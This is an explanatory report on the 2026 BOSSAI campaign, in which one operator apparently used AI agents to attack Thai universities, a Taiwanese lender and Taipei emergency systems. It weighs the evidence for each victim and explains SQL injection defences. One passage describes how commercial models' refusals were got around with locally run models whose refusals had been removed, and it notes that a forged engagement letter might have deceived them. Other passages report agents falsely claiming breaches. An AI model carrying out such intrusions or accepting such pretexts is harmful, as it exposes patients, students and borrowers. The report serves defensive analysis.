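# Universities, financial firms and government systems targeted in the BOSSAI campaign

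## The BOSSAI campaign and how its victims became known

BOSSAI is a set of twelve AI agents that a person in Taiwan used in 2026 to attack organisations. Each agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a scanner or a web browser, to carry out a task in several steps. The threat research unit of Acronis, a Swiss company that makes backup and security software, revealed the campaign on 4 November 2026 in its investigation *BOSSAI*. The researchers describe a single operator who aimed the agents at hundreds of organisations in eleven countries: emergency services, banks and lenders, universities, military systems, online shops, gambling sites and phone directories. The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026) reports that the agents got into systems or collected data at about ten of these organisations, in Taiwan, Thailand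 and Mexico.

Headlines about the campaign focused on Taipei's emergency services. The other victims, including three Thai universities and a Taiwanese lending firm, mostly got a few lines each in the press. The public evidence about these victims comes from the operator's own computer.

### The operator's server

The researchers first took the server for a misconfigured development system, but the operator was running the attacks from it. It held more than 90,000 files. The Hacker News reports that these included the agents' conversations, the operator's command history, hacking tools, credentials and victims' data. The researchers then watched the operation for 12 days, according to both *Lone attacker's AI agents pulled Taipei dispatch records* (Reyes, 2026) and *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (Radar Digital, 2026).

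The conversations record what the operator asked for and what the model replied. The command history records which commands ran and in what order, and the saved data are what came back. Because all of these files are on one machine, an investigator can check an agent's report of success against the output the attack produced. That check matters a good deal for BOSSAI because the agents' reports were often wrong.

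Acronis calls this an unusually detailed view of an attacker's infrastructure, and it is, though 2026 produced a few others like it. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* recounts a case that Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published on 30 July. In that case, an AI agent mistakenly started a file server in its own home directory, which gave the researchers a nearly complete view of the campaign.

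### Twelve agents and one person

*Taiwan operator used 12 AI agents in cyber attacks* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports, from Acronis's research, that the BOSSAI agents did not communicate directly. The operator moved their outputs by hand, often pasting one agent's report into another so that an attack could continue. Acronis calls BOSSAI a "mesh" and describes the agents as working together, which suggests more communication between them than there was.

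Nine of the twelve agents were active during the period the researchers examined. Some maintained the infrastructure, while others scanned for weaknesses, wrote reports, developed tools or carried out attacks. They used open-source penetration-testing platforms, which security professionals use to test their clients' systems by attacking them, and connectors that let a model operate ordinary security tools. The operator ran all this on a fleet of rented virtual servers, local graphics processors and other rented computing power.

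This arrangement allowed a lot of scanning but little follow-up. The operator had instructed the agents not to interrupt, so they worked unsupervised within each task. But when a finding needed a second agent, the operator had to read it and paste it into the next conversation, and Acronis notes that the agents sometimes generated more data than one person could handle. That probably explains part of why the campaign had hundreds of targets but reached only about ten organisations. Errors by the agents and defences that held presumably explain much of the rest.

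Refusals limited which models the operator could use for the attacks. Commercial models helped build the infrastructure and write code, but according to Acronis, they resisted every prompt aimed at finding or exploiting a weakness. Several asked for proof that the requested action was legal and declined to continue when they received none. Open models from Chinese companies also refused hacking instructions, in some cases lecturing the operator on computer-crime law.

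It is unclear how reassuring these refusals are. The researchers point out that nobody knows what the models would have done if the operator had forged an engagement letter, the document in which a client authorises a penetration test. The operator does not seem to have tried this obvious lie. The models also refused only part of the work, after they had already helped to set up the machinery.

The operator therefore ran the attacking agents almost entirely on abliterated models, which are locally run models with their trained refusals removed. These were weaker than the commercial models and ran on too little computing power. According to Lagonsin, some agents reported weaknesses that did not exist, and some mistook failed tests for successful ones. For one of the operator's penetration-testing tools, more than half of the findings rated "high" or "critical" were false positives. An agent's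 claim to have broken into a system is therefore poor evidence that it did, and a list of victims based on such claims would be badly inflated.

### SQL injection

The agents did get data out of universities and a lender, using an old method called SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to send requests to most databases. In an SQL injection attack, the attacker enters database commands into a website's input fields so that the database runs them.

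A records office might bar visitors from its archive and have them fill in a slip printed with "Please bring the file of", followed by a blank. A clerk then does whatever the slip tells him to. Most visitors write a surname, but one adds "and the files of everybody else in the cabinet". If the clerk reads the whole slip as one instruction, he brings back every file in the cabinet. The visitor hasn't picked a lock or bribed anyone. The office's mistake was to treat what he wrote in the blank as part of its own order.

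An attacker can type database commands into a website's search box or login field, or put them in part of a page's address. The site can keep the database from running those commands by treating whatever is entered as text to look up, so the search finds no match. Programmers have had standard ways of doing this for many years, but plenty of older sites don't use them.

An injection point is an input field or parameter that someone has shown to be vulnerable to this trick. An attacker can show this without taking any data, just by seeing that the system reacts to the added text. This matters in several of the BOSSAI cases, because a confirmed injection point means that the operator could probably have taken data, while confirmed extraction requires evidence that the agents copied some out.

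Reyes observes that the campaign succeeded through default passwords, exposed interfaces and SQL injection, none of which were new techniques. The attacks could have been carried out without AI. Acronis' researchers do not dispute this, but they argue that AI let one person try familiar methods against many more organisations at once.

### The findings in Taipei

The most serious confirmed harm in Taiwan, according to The Hacker News, involved emergency-services data. The agents copied dispatch records covering seven Taipei districts from a city's system for 119, Taiwan's ambulance and fire number. Each record gives the time of an incident, the type of response, the status of the case and the location down to the street. Nobody could use the records to track an ambulance live. The agents also found a Taipei fire department platform that exposed patient data from 2018 without a login, including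 ECG readings and video from ambulances. Lagonsin also lists vital signs. Accounts differ on whether anyone took the patient data. Acronis' summary describes confirmed exfiltration of medical data, and Lagonsin counts the patient records as stolen, but The Hacker News points out that the detailed account of the platform describes only exposure. The safer reading is that the agents found the patient records exposed, whereas the extraction of the dispatch records is confirmed.

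### What an attacker's files can establish

Files from an attacker's server are good evidence of what the attacker tried and kept. In a parallel case from December 2026, researchers at Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, examined 6,360 files on an exposed server belonging to a group they call UAT-10147. *Countering AI with AI* (Chen, 2026) reconstructs an operation against a Vietnamese government server from those files. ThreatRoundup's *UAT-10147’s Exposed Server Shows AI Scales Attacks, Not Success* (2026) reports that the logs covered scans of more than 650,000 systems, and that one of the group's attacks worked on 24 of the 13,028 machines in its list, or fewer than one in 500. The target lists alone would have suggested far more damage than the logs of results show.

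Files from the operator's server don't include the victims' records of the attacks. A victim's logs would record which requests arrived, which a filter stopped, how long an intruder stayed, and whether the intruder altered anything. A file of stolen records on the operator's server is strong evidence that data left the victim, but the lack of such a file is much weaker evidence that none did, because the operator may have deleted it or kept it elsewhere, and this operator had a fleet of servers.

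The evidence is also limited because the observation lasted only twelve days. 張 (2026) reports in *駭客入侵消防救護系統！賣OHCA資訊協助殯葬業搶大體* that Taiwanese investigators, who have since accused three men of running BOSSAI, date the attacks on emergency systems from April 2026, months before Acronis published its findings. Saved files and command histories can show activity from before the observation began, but only as far back as the operator kept them.

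One sign already suggests that the server gave an incomplete picture. At the login portal of Taiwan's national fire agency, the researchers found attempts to guess passwords but no confirmed access. The police, who worked from abnormal connection records in the targeted systems, allege that the suspects broke into rescue and ambulance information systems at that agency and at the fire department in Taoyuan, a city west of Taipei, according to 報新聞's *駭入消防救護系統、截聽派遣無線電搶喪葬生意 中壢警溯源再逮4人2人羈押* (2026). No court has tested the allegation, and the police may be describing different systems from the portal. Still, "no confirmed access" in the BOSSAI material is best read as meaning that the researchers could see no access from the operator's side.

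The evidence is fuller for another attack on Taiwan, in July 2026, when hackers used AI agents against government agencies. The security company Dream recovered the attackers' workspace, an archive of roughly 1,400 files. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs also confirmed the attack and said the hackers were overseas, as Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports. The ministry said the affected agencies had repaired the damage, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*. This attack is separate from BOSSAI, though the two are easy to confuse because both involve AI agents, Taiwanese government systems and a cache of the attacker's own files.

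Press coverage of BOSSAI does not independently confirm the claims about the universities, the lender or the Mexican phone records. The Hacker News and Lagonsin both retell the Acronis research, and Reyes acknowledges working from The Hacker News, so a figure that appears in all three articles still has only one source. The articles are useful mainly where they differ, as they do on the patient records.

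That one source, Acronis, also sells security products, so it gains when AI attacks look formidable. 中央社's *Acronis推動AI原生策略 邁向MSP自主IT新時代* (2026), a company text carried by Taiwan's Central News Agency, advertises Acronis' security and data-protection products and says that Taiwan's financial and government bodies, which are among the kinds of organisation BOSSAI attacked, trust the company. In June Acronis had launched a product that monitors how businesses use generative AI and blocks malicious prompts (中央社, *Acronis發表AI安全新方案 強化企業治理*, 2026).

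The interest probably affects the framing more than the findings. For instance, Acronis refers to "persistent espionage campaigns" in its introduction, but in the summary just above, it calls the operator's aims unclear and presumes that the motive was money. But the researchers also write at length about refusals, invented weaknesses and an operator overwhelmed by bad output, none of which makes the threat look bigger.

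## What counts as a victim: targeted, attacked, accessed, data taken

Acronis's largest figure, hundreds of organisations in eleven countries, includes all those the operator targeted with the agents. Most of them probably lost nothing, and some may never have received a request from the agents. To identify the victims, the organisations must be sorted by how far the agents got.

An organisation counts as *targeted* if the operator or an agent put it on a list, scanned it or attacked it. Scanning means sending requests to a system to learn what software it runs and where it might be weak. *Attacked* means an agent tried to get in, for instance by guessing passwords or entering database commands into a form. *Accessed* (confirmed access) requires evidence that the agents got into a system, and *data taken* (confirmed extraction) requires evidence that they copied something out of it.

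The levels don't measure how much harm followed. A copied table of website administrators and a copied list of emergency calls are at the same level, though most people would mind the second more.

### From hundreds to about ten

The Hacker News reports that the agents "collected data or accessed systems" at about ten organisations in Taiwan, Thailand and Mexico. This count combines the two highest levels, accessed and data taken, so it doesn't show how many of the organisations had data taken.

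Reyes reports that the agents attacked about 15 more organisations without a confirmed break-in. In at least eight other countries, they had scanned or queued targets but had not yet attacked any when the researchers looked. Both figures come from a single investigation by Acronis, which Reyes cites through The Hacker News's retelling.

The agents attacked roughly 25 of the "hundreds" of targets, including the ten or so that they reached. That is one target in eight if "hundreds" means two hundred, and one in twenty if it means five hundred. If the eleven countries reported are Taiwan, Thailand, Mexico and the eight others, every known attack hit an organisation in one of the first three. The country count is slightly uncertain because Acronis writes "eleven" and The Hacker News "at least 11". The lists and scans in the other eight countries are evidence of what the operator meant to do next,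 not of damage there.

Target counts can also mislead if they confuse systems with institutions. In Thailand, the operator selected 489 potential targets across 45 institutions, or almost eleven per institution, so the 489 must mostly be separate systems. Counting each one as an institution would give hundreds of institutions in Thai higher education alone, rather than 45.

Spring News' *BOSSAI แฮกเกอร์คุม AI 12 ตัวโจมตีทั่วโลก* (2026) reports that the campaign scanned 45 Thai universities and extracted data from three. Separating scanning from data extraction is useful, but "scanned" may be too strong for some of the 45. According to Lagonsin, the operator found the university targets with infrastructure search tools. These tools generally search a catalogue of internet-connected systems that someone else has already scanned, so an attacker can find a university without contacting it.

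How capable an attacker appears depends on which organisations are counted as targets. EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) describes a separate campaign in which human operators, with help from AI, ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations during August and September. Unit 42 found unauthorised access or data retrieval at ten of them. That is a much higher share than BOSSAI's ten out of hundreds, but the BOSSAI total includes organisations that were only in a queue, while the operators in the other campaign ran operations against all 19. If only organisations that were attacked are counted, BOSSAI reached about ten out of 25, which is much closer. Both ratios are rough, and Unit 42 couldn't link every operation to a specific target.

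### The disclosed cases

The press accounts describe enough individual cases to check the totals against them. Sorted by level, the cases in The Hacker News, Reyes and Lagonsin look like this:

| Level | Case | What the accounts establish |
|---|---|---|
| Data taken | Taipei emergency dispatch system | Agents copied dispatch records |
| Data taken | Taiwanese lending firm | Agents copied account data |
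| Data taken | Three Thai universities | Agents copied administrator or student data |
| Accessed | Taiwanese supplier of fire-dispatch technology | Agents logged into a database with a default password |
| Accessed; accounts differ on copying | Taipei fire department patient platform | Agents found patient records open without a login |
| Attacked | Two other Thai universities | Injection points, but no confirmed data theft |
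| Attacked | Taiwan's national fire agency | Password guessing, but no confirmed access |
| Attacked | Taiwanese emergency management information system | Agents found a weakness, but no confirmed compromise |
| Attacked, level uncertain | Mobile-payment service | Agents found a flaw in how it checks cards |
| Scanned | Taiwan's national disaster-response centre | A tool reported a flaw that did not exist |
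| Scanned | Fire department systems in five Taiwanese cities | Agents identified the software in use |
| Found, then dropped | Honduran military system | An agent judged it out of scope |
| No break-in reported | Mexican household phone records | The operator compiled and scraped directories |

Seven organisations in the table meet the standard for confirmed access or confirmed extraction. That leaves about three of the "about ten" to find.

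The Mexican records probably fill part of the gap. Mexico is one of the three countries in which the agents "collected data or accessed systems", but none of the three articles describes a break-in at a Mexican organisation. Either the count includes data that the operator gathered without breaking in, or Acronis found a Mexican intrusion that the press didn't report. The first seems more likely, because the "or" allows for data collected without access to a system. One of the Mexican record sets came from a directory site, which would make eight organisations, and the public bodies whose data went into the other set could bring the total to ten or eleven. Adding the two Thai universities with injection points to the eight would also make ten. The articles don't show which list Acronis used, so only the original seven can be relied on.

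The roughly 15 attacked organisations are harder to identify. Four clearly belong in this group: the two universities, the fire agency and whoever runs the emergency management system. Adding the payment service, the disaster-response centre and the five city fire departments brings the total to eleven, but only if a scan counts as an attack. So a few of the attacked organisations, perhaps many, have no public description.

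### Cases that fit the levels badly

The two universities with injection points but no known theft are hard to classify. The agents had probably got each university's database to run a fragment of what they sent, which goes beyond probing. But that doesn't show that the agents read anything, as "accessed" would suggest, so the evidence only supports calling these universities "attacked, with a confirmed weakness".

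The number of injection points is a poor measure of the number of thefts. Lagonsin reports 16 confirmed injection points at the Taiwanese lender, all openings at one firm. If the agents had not extracted account data, the lender would be in the same category as the two universities.

The agents used default credentials to log into the database administration panel of the supplier of fire-dispatch technology, and gained access to at least 18 tables. This counts as confirmed access, even though they didn't have to defeat a serious defence and then failed to install a web shell, a small program that would have let the operator run commands on the server.

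Whether the supplier also lost data depends on what "access to tables" means. An agent receives a copy of any table contents it displays, and the operator's server kept the agents' conversations, so a thorough look can leave nearly the same trace as a small theft. An agent that only listed the tables' names would have taken almost nothing. The Hacker News describes the result as access, and classifying the case as "data taken" would be a guess.

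The Mexican phone records don't fit on the scale, which starts from organisations and their systems and has no good place for people whose details were gathered from elsewhere. Reyes reports that the operator built about 206,800 of the records from government statistics, postal code lists and telecom authority data. Lagonsin adds roughly 124,000 scraped from the directory site, meaning that software copied its listings in bulk. Together the two sets come to about 330,000 records, by far the largest number attached to the campaign. No account describes a break-in behind either set, so it would be wrong to describe the records as stolen from a Mexican organisation, though the households listed may care very little about this distinction.

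### Two mismatches in Acronis's findings

In its summary, Acronis places the confirmed breaches at "universities and emergency services providers". This leaves out the lender, although the more detailed findings include the lender's injection points and extracted account data. By the definitions above, the lender is as much a victim as the three universities.

Acronis may have applied a stricter test in the summary than in the body of its research, for example by leaving out a theft that looked small. Or the researchers may have named only the two sectors they thought most important, leaving the lender out of a short bullet point. The second explanation is more plausible, because the finding about the lender is specific and nothing in the published accounts casts doubt on it. The summary therefore can't be relied on as a complete list of the sectors that lost data.

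The other, more important mismatch concerns medical data. Acronis's summary refers to stolen medical data, but the detailed account of the Taipei patient platform describes only exposure. Lagonsin's article likewise lists patient care records among the stolen data in its opening but later says only that the platform "exposed" them.

The missing medical data probably did not come from the universities, since press accounts of those cases mention administrator and student records but no health data. That leaves the emergency services, and there are at least three ways to reconcile the statements. The researchers may have classed the dispatch records as medical because some of them concern ambulance calls. Or an agent may have opened some patient records to find out what they were, which would have put copies on the operator's server, and the researchers called this exfiltration. Neither would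 amount to a bulk theft of patient files. It is also possible that such a theft did happen and the detailed account leaves it out.

Exposure alone is serious for the patients, because anyone who found the platform could have read their records, with or without BOSSAI, and the operator's files can't show who else did. Theft calls for a different response, because closing the platform would not recover any records the operator had copied.

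### Why an agent's report isn't a breach

According to Lagonsin, more than half of the severe weaknesses flagged by one of the operator's tools were false positives. Even when a weakness is real, an agent still has to exploit it, get past any other defences, and find something worth copying.

A severity label describes how bad a weakness would be if it existed, so it doesn't help to sort real findings from false ones. The scan of Taiwan's disaster-response centre reported a flaw that would have let an attacker run programs on the centre's server, which is about as severe as weaknesses get, but the flaw did not exist. If the researchers had accepted the label, the centre might have appeared in the news as a victim.

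In ordinary security work, an AI agent re-graded 75% of 9,967 high-severity findings about cloud systems, according to Markovic's *Most high-severity cloud security findings are downgraded* (2026). About half of its verdicts relied on evidence from beyond the component that had triggered the warning. A finding with a lower grade may still be a real weakness that is harmless where it sits, rather than a false positive. An outside attacker will often lack the surrounding evidence, so BOSSAI's agents were in a worse position to judge severity than a company's own security team.

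The abliterated models do not account for all the false positives. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, built a test of whether AI models can tell real vulnerabilities from safe code that looks risky. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test*, reports many false positives in that test too.

When the agents misread a failed test as a success, they can report a break-in that never happened. For anyone counting victims, this is worse than a false positive, which reports a weakness that doesn't exist. The mistake is easy to make. Many websites, for instance, answer a blocked request with an ordinary-looking page, and a weak model may treat any page as proof that its attack worked. Checking for data from the target, such as rows from a table, guards against both errors.

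The published error rate covers one tool and only the more severe findings, so halving every number in the campaign would be a mistake.

Lagonsin reports that the local models also sometimes missed targets. Checking claimed successes can't reveal a weakness that no agent noticed, or an intrusion that left no evidence on the server the researchers examined. 張 reports that Taiwanese investigators allege the suspects took emergency dispatch information from central and local fire systems and sold it to funeral businesses. If that allegation is confirmed for the national fire agency, the agency will move from "attacked" to "data taken".

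## Universities in Thailand

Universities in Thailand are the best documented victims of BOSSAI apart from Taiwan's emergency services. The agents copied data from three of the universities through SQL injection and found injection points at two more. The press accounts do not name any of the five.

### From 489 systems to three universities

The operator started with 489 potential targets at 45 institutions. Lagonsin reports confirmed injection points at five universities (11% of the institutions) and confirmed extraction at three of them (7%). None of the accounts describes any success at the other 40.

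The operator gave priority to the targets that seemed most likely to be vulnerable, so the agents probably began with the worst-looking sites. These percentages therefore don't measure how weak Thai universities are in general. iiab.live's *List of universities and colleges in Thailand*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, gives 310 colleges, universities and other tertiary institutes in 2018. The 45 on the operator's list are about one in seven of these, if both counts use the same definition of an institution.

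The percentages also don't show how often an attack worked, because the agents probably didn't attack all 45 universities. Across the whole campaign, Reyes counted about 15 organisations that the agents attacked without a confirmed break-in. At least two of those were Taiwanese, so at most about 13 were Thai universities. Even if none of the five universities with injection points are among those 13, the agents attacked no more than about 18, fewer than half of the list. Five successes out of 18 would be 28%, and the true rate could be a good deal higher, because some of the 13 were probably not universities.

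This estimate is rough because it relies on two rounded totals and assumes that Acronis counted failed tests for SQL injection as attacks. If Acronis counted them as scans, the agents may have tried many more than 18 universities.

### Listed or scanned

Spring News reports that the campaign scanned all 45 institutions, citing a Facebook post by Thailand's National Cyber Security Agency. The Hacker News reports only that the operator selected them.

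The operator most likely listed systems at 45 institutions, and the agents scanned an unknown number of them. Spring News describes the 489 as connection points or subsystems that might be open to attack, which suggests a list of candidates. The article also presents both figures as part of Acronis's findings. The Thai agency could have its own evidence, because scans leave traces in the logs of the systems they reach, but a separate count from those logs would be unlikely to produce exactly 45 and 489.

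A university can't rely on its logs to determine whether it was on the list. If kept long enough, the logs would show a scan by the agents, but not a lookup in someone else's catalogue of internet-connected systems.

### The two universities without a confirmed theft

Lagonsin writes that two universities had injection points "but no confirmed data theft". Spring News reports that confirmation of whether any data had left them was still under way. The Thai wording implies that somebody was checking, though the article doesn't identify who. The wording may just be a loose paraphrase of Acronis.

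Lagonsin's article came out on 18 November, six days after the Thai one, but it retells research that Acronis published on 4 November, so it isn't evidence that a check had finished and found nothing. The theft is best described as unproven, and a check may still be open.

The weakness is also less certain at these two universities. The copied data proves that the injection worked at the other three, but the finding for these two depends on Acronis having checked the agents' reports, which were often unreliable. The researchers rejected the false report about Taiwan's disaster-response centre, so they presumably checked the reports about the universities with the same care.

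The agents might have found an injection point but taken nothing for several ordinary reasons. The database may have blocked access to the tables that held anything interesting, or a filter may have blocked the longer requests needed to copy them. Acronis describes the agents producing a large amount of output, so the operator may never have acted on the finding. The universities' logs could help distinguish these possibilities. A long run of strange requests to one page, with unusually large replies, would suggest that data was taken.

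### What the agents copied

The agents extracted an administrator table with 2,563 rows from one university and student information from what Lagonsin calls "others". The plural suggests that both of the remaining universities lost student data. The first may have lost some too.

An administrator table usually lists the accounts that can manage a website or the application behind it. Each row typically holds a username and a scrambled password, and often a name, an email address and a role, such as editor or registrar.

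The scrambling, called hashing, works in one direction. When someone sets a password, the site runs it through a mathematical function and stores the result. At the next login, it does the same with the typed password and compares the results. A thief who copies the stored results can't reverse the function, but he can run millions of likely passwords through it and look for matches. Older functions are fast, so weak passwords can be found quickly. Newer ones are deliberately slow to hinder this guessing. Some badly built sites skip hashing and store passwords as typed.

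The table's 2,563 rows are probably not all administrators, because that would be a very large number for one university's website. The table more plausibly includes lecturers and office staff who log in to do one job, such as entering grades. It may also include test accounts, duplicates and people who left years ago, so the number of people affected is probably below 2,563. The number with real control over a system is probably far smaller.

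A thief with a working administrator password could log in, read whatever records that account can open, and change pages or data. The thief could also try the same password on the owner's email, because people reuse passwords. A list of staff names, roles and addresses helps someone write a convincing message to the finance office, even without passwords.

In a general warning about leaks, Spring News says that data such as administrators' passwords could enable impersonation, phone scams and access to further systems. None of the accounts establishes that the copied table contained passwords, or whether any such passwords were hashed or still worked.

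The accounts give even less detail about the students, omitting how many there were, the years the records cover and the fields the agents copied. A list of names and faculties may contain little more than a printed graduation programme, but a fraudster who also had national identity numbers, birth dates and phone numbers would have enough to pose as a student, or to call one and pose convincingly as the university.

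An older Thai leak was disclosed more fully, so those affected knew which system had failed and what data had been exposed. Leesa-nguansuk (2022) reported in *Students' exam data sold on web* that the country's council of university presidents had admitted a leak from the central admissions system and said that hackers had sold the names, identity card details and grades of more than 23,000 applicants. The newspaper also reported a suspicion that a university employee was behind the leak. If so, fixing website vulnerabilities would not have prevented it.

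Even student records with little detail can be valuable to a buyer who can combine them with other data. *How Thailand's Data Breaches Put Digital Government at Risk* (Chaiyaporn, 2026) says a customer could reportedly look up a person's national identity details, address and vehicle information for a few hundred baht, roughly the price of a meal out. A buyer could then use a name and faculty from a university database to find much more personal information. However, no account reports that the operator sold the Thai data, and Acronis only presumes that he wanted money.

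### ThaiCERT's advice

ThaiCERT, Thailand's national computer emergency team, works with the National Cyber Security Agency to help organisations prepare for attacks. Spring News published six recommendations that ThaiCERT issued to all organisations in response to this kind of threat. Some would have helped the universities much more than others.

| ThaiCERT's recommendation | Effect on the SQL injection attacks |
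|---|---|
| Check internet-facing websites and APIs regularly for weaknesses | Would find the injection points, if the check tests input fields |
| Update systems and close weaknesses as soon as they are found | Would stop the attacks, if someone repairs the faulty code |
| Use multi-factor login | Would not stop them |
| Limit access to data by role | Would not stop them, but could reduce what the agents copied |
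| Watch logs for unusual scanning or extraction | Could interrupt an attack, if staff react in time |
| Rehearse the response to an incident | Would help only afterwards |

(An API is a connection through which programs, rather than people, exchange data with a system.)

Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. It protects accounts, but an attacker using SQL injection doesn't need an account. The attacker retrieves data through the website's existing connection to its database.

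A login page can itself be vulnerable. In January 2026, the CERT Coordination Center described an SQL injection flaw in the login function of the BeeS Examination Tool, an exam portal that more than 100 universities use (*BeeS Software Solutions BeeS Examination Tool (BET) portal contains SQL injection vulnerability*). An attacker could have used the login form to extract student data or alter the database. A second login step would not have helped because the attack would already have happened. The company has since fixed the portal.

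Multi-factor login would still have helped the university whose administrator table was stolen, because a thief who worked out a password from the table would also have needed the login code. It would have made no difference to students whose records the agents had already copied.

How much prompt updates help depends on the software's developers. After researchers found an SQL injection flaw in Chamilo, a platform for running online courses, its developers fixed it in a new version, according to OffSeq, a site that tracks software weaknesses. A university using Chamilo only had to install that version. OffSeq's *CVE-2025-9444* describes a similar flaw in a system for submitting student projects, but that system had no official update. Its users had to filter incoming requests, restrict access to the administration page or, if they could get to the code, rewrite it.

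A site that a faculty built for itself ten years ago has no vendor to send out updates. The operator's list had almost eleven systems per institution, and a central IT office may not know who maintains all of them. The press accounts don't identify the software at the five universities. If all five used the same product, a single fix from its maker might have protected them all, whereas sites built separately would each need their own fix.

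The direct remedy for SQL injection is the parameterised query. The program sends the database a fixed command with a placeholder and sends the visitor's text separately, so the database treats that text only as data and never as a command. ThaiCERT's six points, as Spring News gives them, don't mention parameterised queries, which fall under the general advice to close weaknesses. That is reasonable in advice for every kind of organisation, but a university's web developers would get more use from this measure than from most of the list.

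Limiting access by role could have helped against injection, but only if the limits covered the website's database account as well as staff. Many sites let that account read every table, though a page that displays news needs only the news table. If the page's account can't open the student table, an injection point on that page can't be used to copy student records. The limit helps much less on a page that displays student records.

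### Orders about a different flaw

Neither the higher-education ministry nor any Thai university appears to have commented publicly on BOSSAI by early December 2026. The ministry was already worried about a different weakness in university websites before Acronis published its research.

On 22 October the minister ordered checks and upgrades of systems that use PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. The order gave priority to universities and teaching hospitals, as รัตนภักดี (2026) reported in the Thai newspaper Daily News. The minister was responding to a set of flaws called PHP2Shell, which could let an attacker take over a server or steal data without logging in. Nam (2026) reports in *PHP security flaws alarm Korean government, companies* that the flaws scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity and that an estimated 110,000 hosts in South Korea alone were vulnerable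 before the fixes came out.

Thailand's national cybersecurity committee then pressed every ministry to adopt multi-factor login and deal with PHP2Shell within 180 days, according to Post Today's *กมช. ยกระดับไซเบอร์ภาครัฐ กำชับทุกกระทรวงใช้ MFA แก้ช่องโหว่ PHP* (2026). The article appeared on 5 November, the day after Acronis published its research, but the timing looks coincidental because PHP2Shell had already been public for two weeks.

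A university could carry out all of this and still be vulnerable to BOSSAI's attacks. PHP2Shell is a fault in PHP itself, so installing a new version fixes it for every site on the server. SQL injection comes from the way a programmer wrote a particular page, and the page will usually have the same flaw under the new version. The orders may still have helped indirectly, if they made universities list their old websites and find someone responsible for each.

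### How exposed Thai university websites are

Post Today's *ย้อนมองไทยท่ามกลางวิกฤติโลก เมื่อภัยไซเบอร์ใกล้ตัวกว่าที่คิด* (2026) counts 3,502 cyberattacks on Thailand in ten months of 2026, or eleven to twelve a day. It also ranks the country second in Asia-Pacific as a target of ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays. These figures cover many kinds of attack and victim. They don't separate out universities or show how many university sites have injection points.

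Universities attract attackers with different aims. Radware's *Cyber Escalation in Southeast Asia* lists universities among the targets of AnonSecKh, a group whose attacks on Thailand followed political incidents. A politically motivated group may pick a university because it is well known, so its choice of targets is weak evidence that their websites are insecure.

SQL injection against universities is common well beyond Thailand. *260224 Global Indiscriminate SQL Injection Campaign*, a security company's analysis from February 2026, describes automated attacks that compromised several universities along with government and commercial sites. The company concluded that the attackers wanted to compromise as many systems as possible and cared little who owned them. They used sqlmap, a free tool that automates SQL injection. Lagonsin lists sqlmap among the tools connected to BOSSAI.

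One person could attack universities in bulk long before AI agents existed. Campus Technology's *‘Rasputin’ Hacker Targets 60 Universities, Government Agencies* (2017) describes a Russian-speaking criminal who used his own SQL injection tool against more than 60 universities and government bodies in the United States and Britain, more institutions than were on the BOSSAI operator's Thai list. The agents may have saved the BOSSAI operator from having to write such a tool and read its results, but the Thai cases alone are weak evidence that AI extended what a lone attacker can do.

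According to the BOSSAI findings, at least five Thai universities had websites vulnerable to SQL injection in 2026, assuming Acronis correctly confirmed the flaw at the two where no theft occurred. The real number is probably higher, because the operator listed only about a seventh of the country's institutions, the agents may have attacked fewer than half of those, and their models sometimes missed targets. Estimating how much higher would require testing a representative sample of Thai university sites with permission.

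## Financial companies

The agents also used SQL injection against a lending firm in Taiwan and copied account information from its database. Another finding was that a mobile-payment service let users link a card with the wrong security code. The press accounts describe no other findings about individual financial companies, although Acronis lists "banks and lenders" among the operator's targets.

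Data was taken from the lender. The payment service had a weakness, but nobody is known to have exploited it. Nothing in the accounts suggests that the lender runs the payment service, or that the operator used the lender's data to test cards, although a reader could take the two findings for one incident because Lagonsin reports them in consecutive sentences.

### Sixteen injection points at one lender

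All 16 of the lender's injection points led to the database system behind its website, which Lagonsin calls the "Microsoft SQL Server backend", so a thief needs only one of them.

The number reflects how the site was built more than how much the agents took. A loan application form can easily have a dozen fields, and a programmer who handles one unsafely will usually handle the others the same way. Testing tools generally count each field or parameter separately, so one repeated mistake can produce a long list of flaws.

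The number of fields matters more for the repair, because if the firm fixed only the one used to extract the data, an attacker could come back through any of the other 15.

An agent that misreads one reply from a website can make the same mistake with 16 similar replies, so the copied data is better evidence than the count of 16. The same is true for the three Thai universities.

### What the account information may include

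The Hacker News reports that the agents pulled data from an account table. Reyes, who worked from that article, says the table was taken, but the original wording could also describe a partial copy. None of the reports gives a row count for this table, although Lagonsin gives one for the Thai administrator table, so it isn't possible to estimate how many people the theft affected.

In a lender's database, "account" could mean a login, a loan or a bank account into which the firm pays the money it lends. If it meant logins, the table probably held usernames and perhaps hashed passwords. If it meant loans, the table would have held each borrower's name, the amount owed and the repayment dates.

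If the table held staff logins, the main danger is that someone uses them to enter the firm's systems and read its loan files. If it held borrowers' details, the borrowers are already exposed, even if the firm changes its passwords.

The evidence of extraction covers only the account table, and none of the sources describes the agents copying loan applications or identity documents. The agents may have been able to, since a lender's website has to store applications somewhere and the same injection points might have given access to them.

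### Why a lender's records are sensitive

People give lenders information they would not give most companies. A loan application typically asks for a national identity number, employer, income, existing debts, bank account and phone number. Some lenders also ask for relatives or friends they can contact. Borrowers can do little if their identity number or income details are stolen, whereas they can quickly replace a stolen password.

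A fraudster can use such details even without a password. A caller who knows which firm someone borrowed from and how much they still owe will sound as if he works there. He could demand that the borrower send an overdue payment to a new account, or offer a cheaper loan for a fee. Borrowers who are short of money have more reason than most people to listen to such an offer.

Scammers in Taiwan already use this kind of impersonation. A 2026 report on scams there by GASA, an international anti-scam alliance, and Whoscall, a caller-identification app, describes scammers who pose as a bank's customer service staff, claim that a payment needs verification and persuade the victim to hand over payment codes. 台灣大紀元's *AI助駭客偷百萬個資 數發部：慎防精準詐騙* (2026) reports that on 11 November Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs warned of scams tailored to their victims, after leaks at more than ten companies and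 online platforms affected more than a million personal records.

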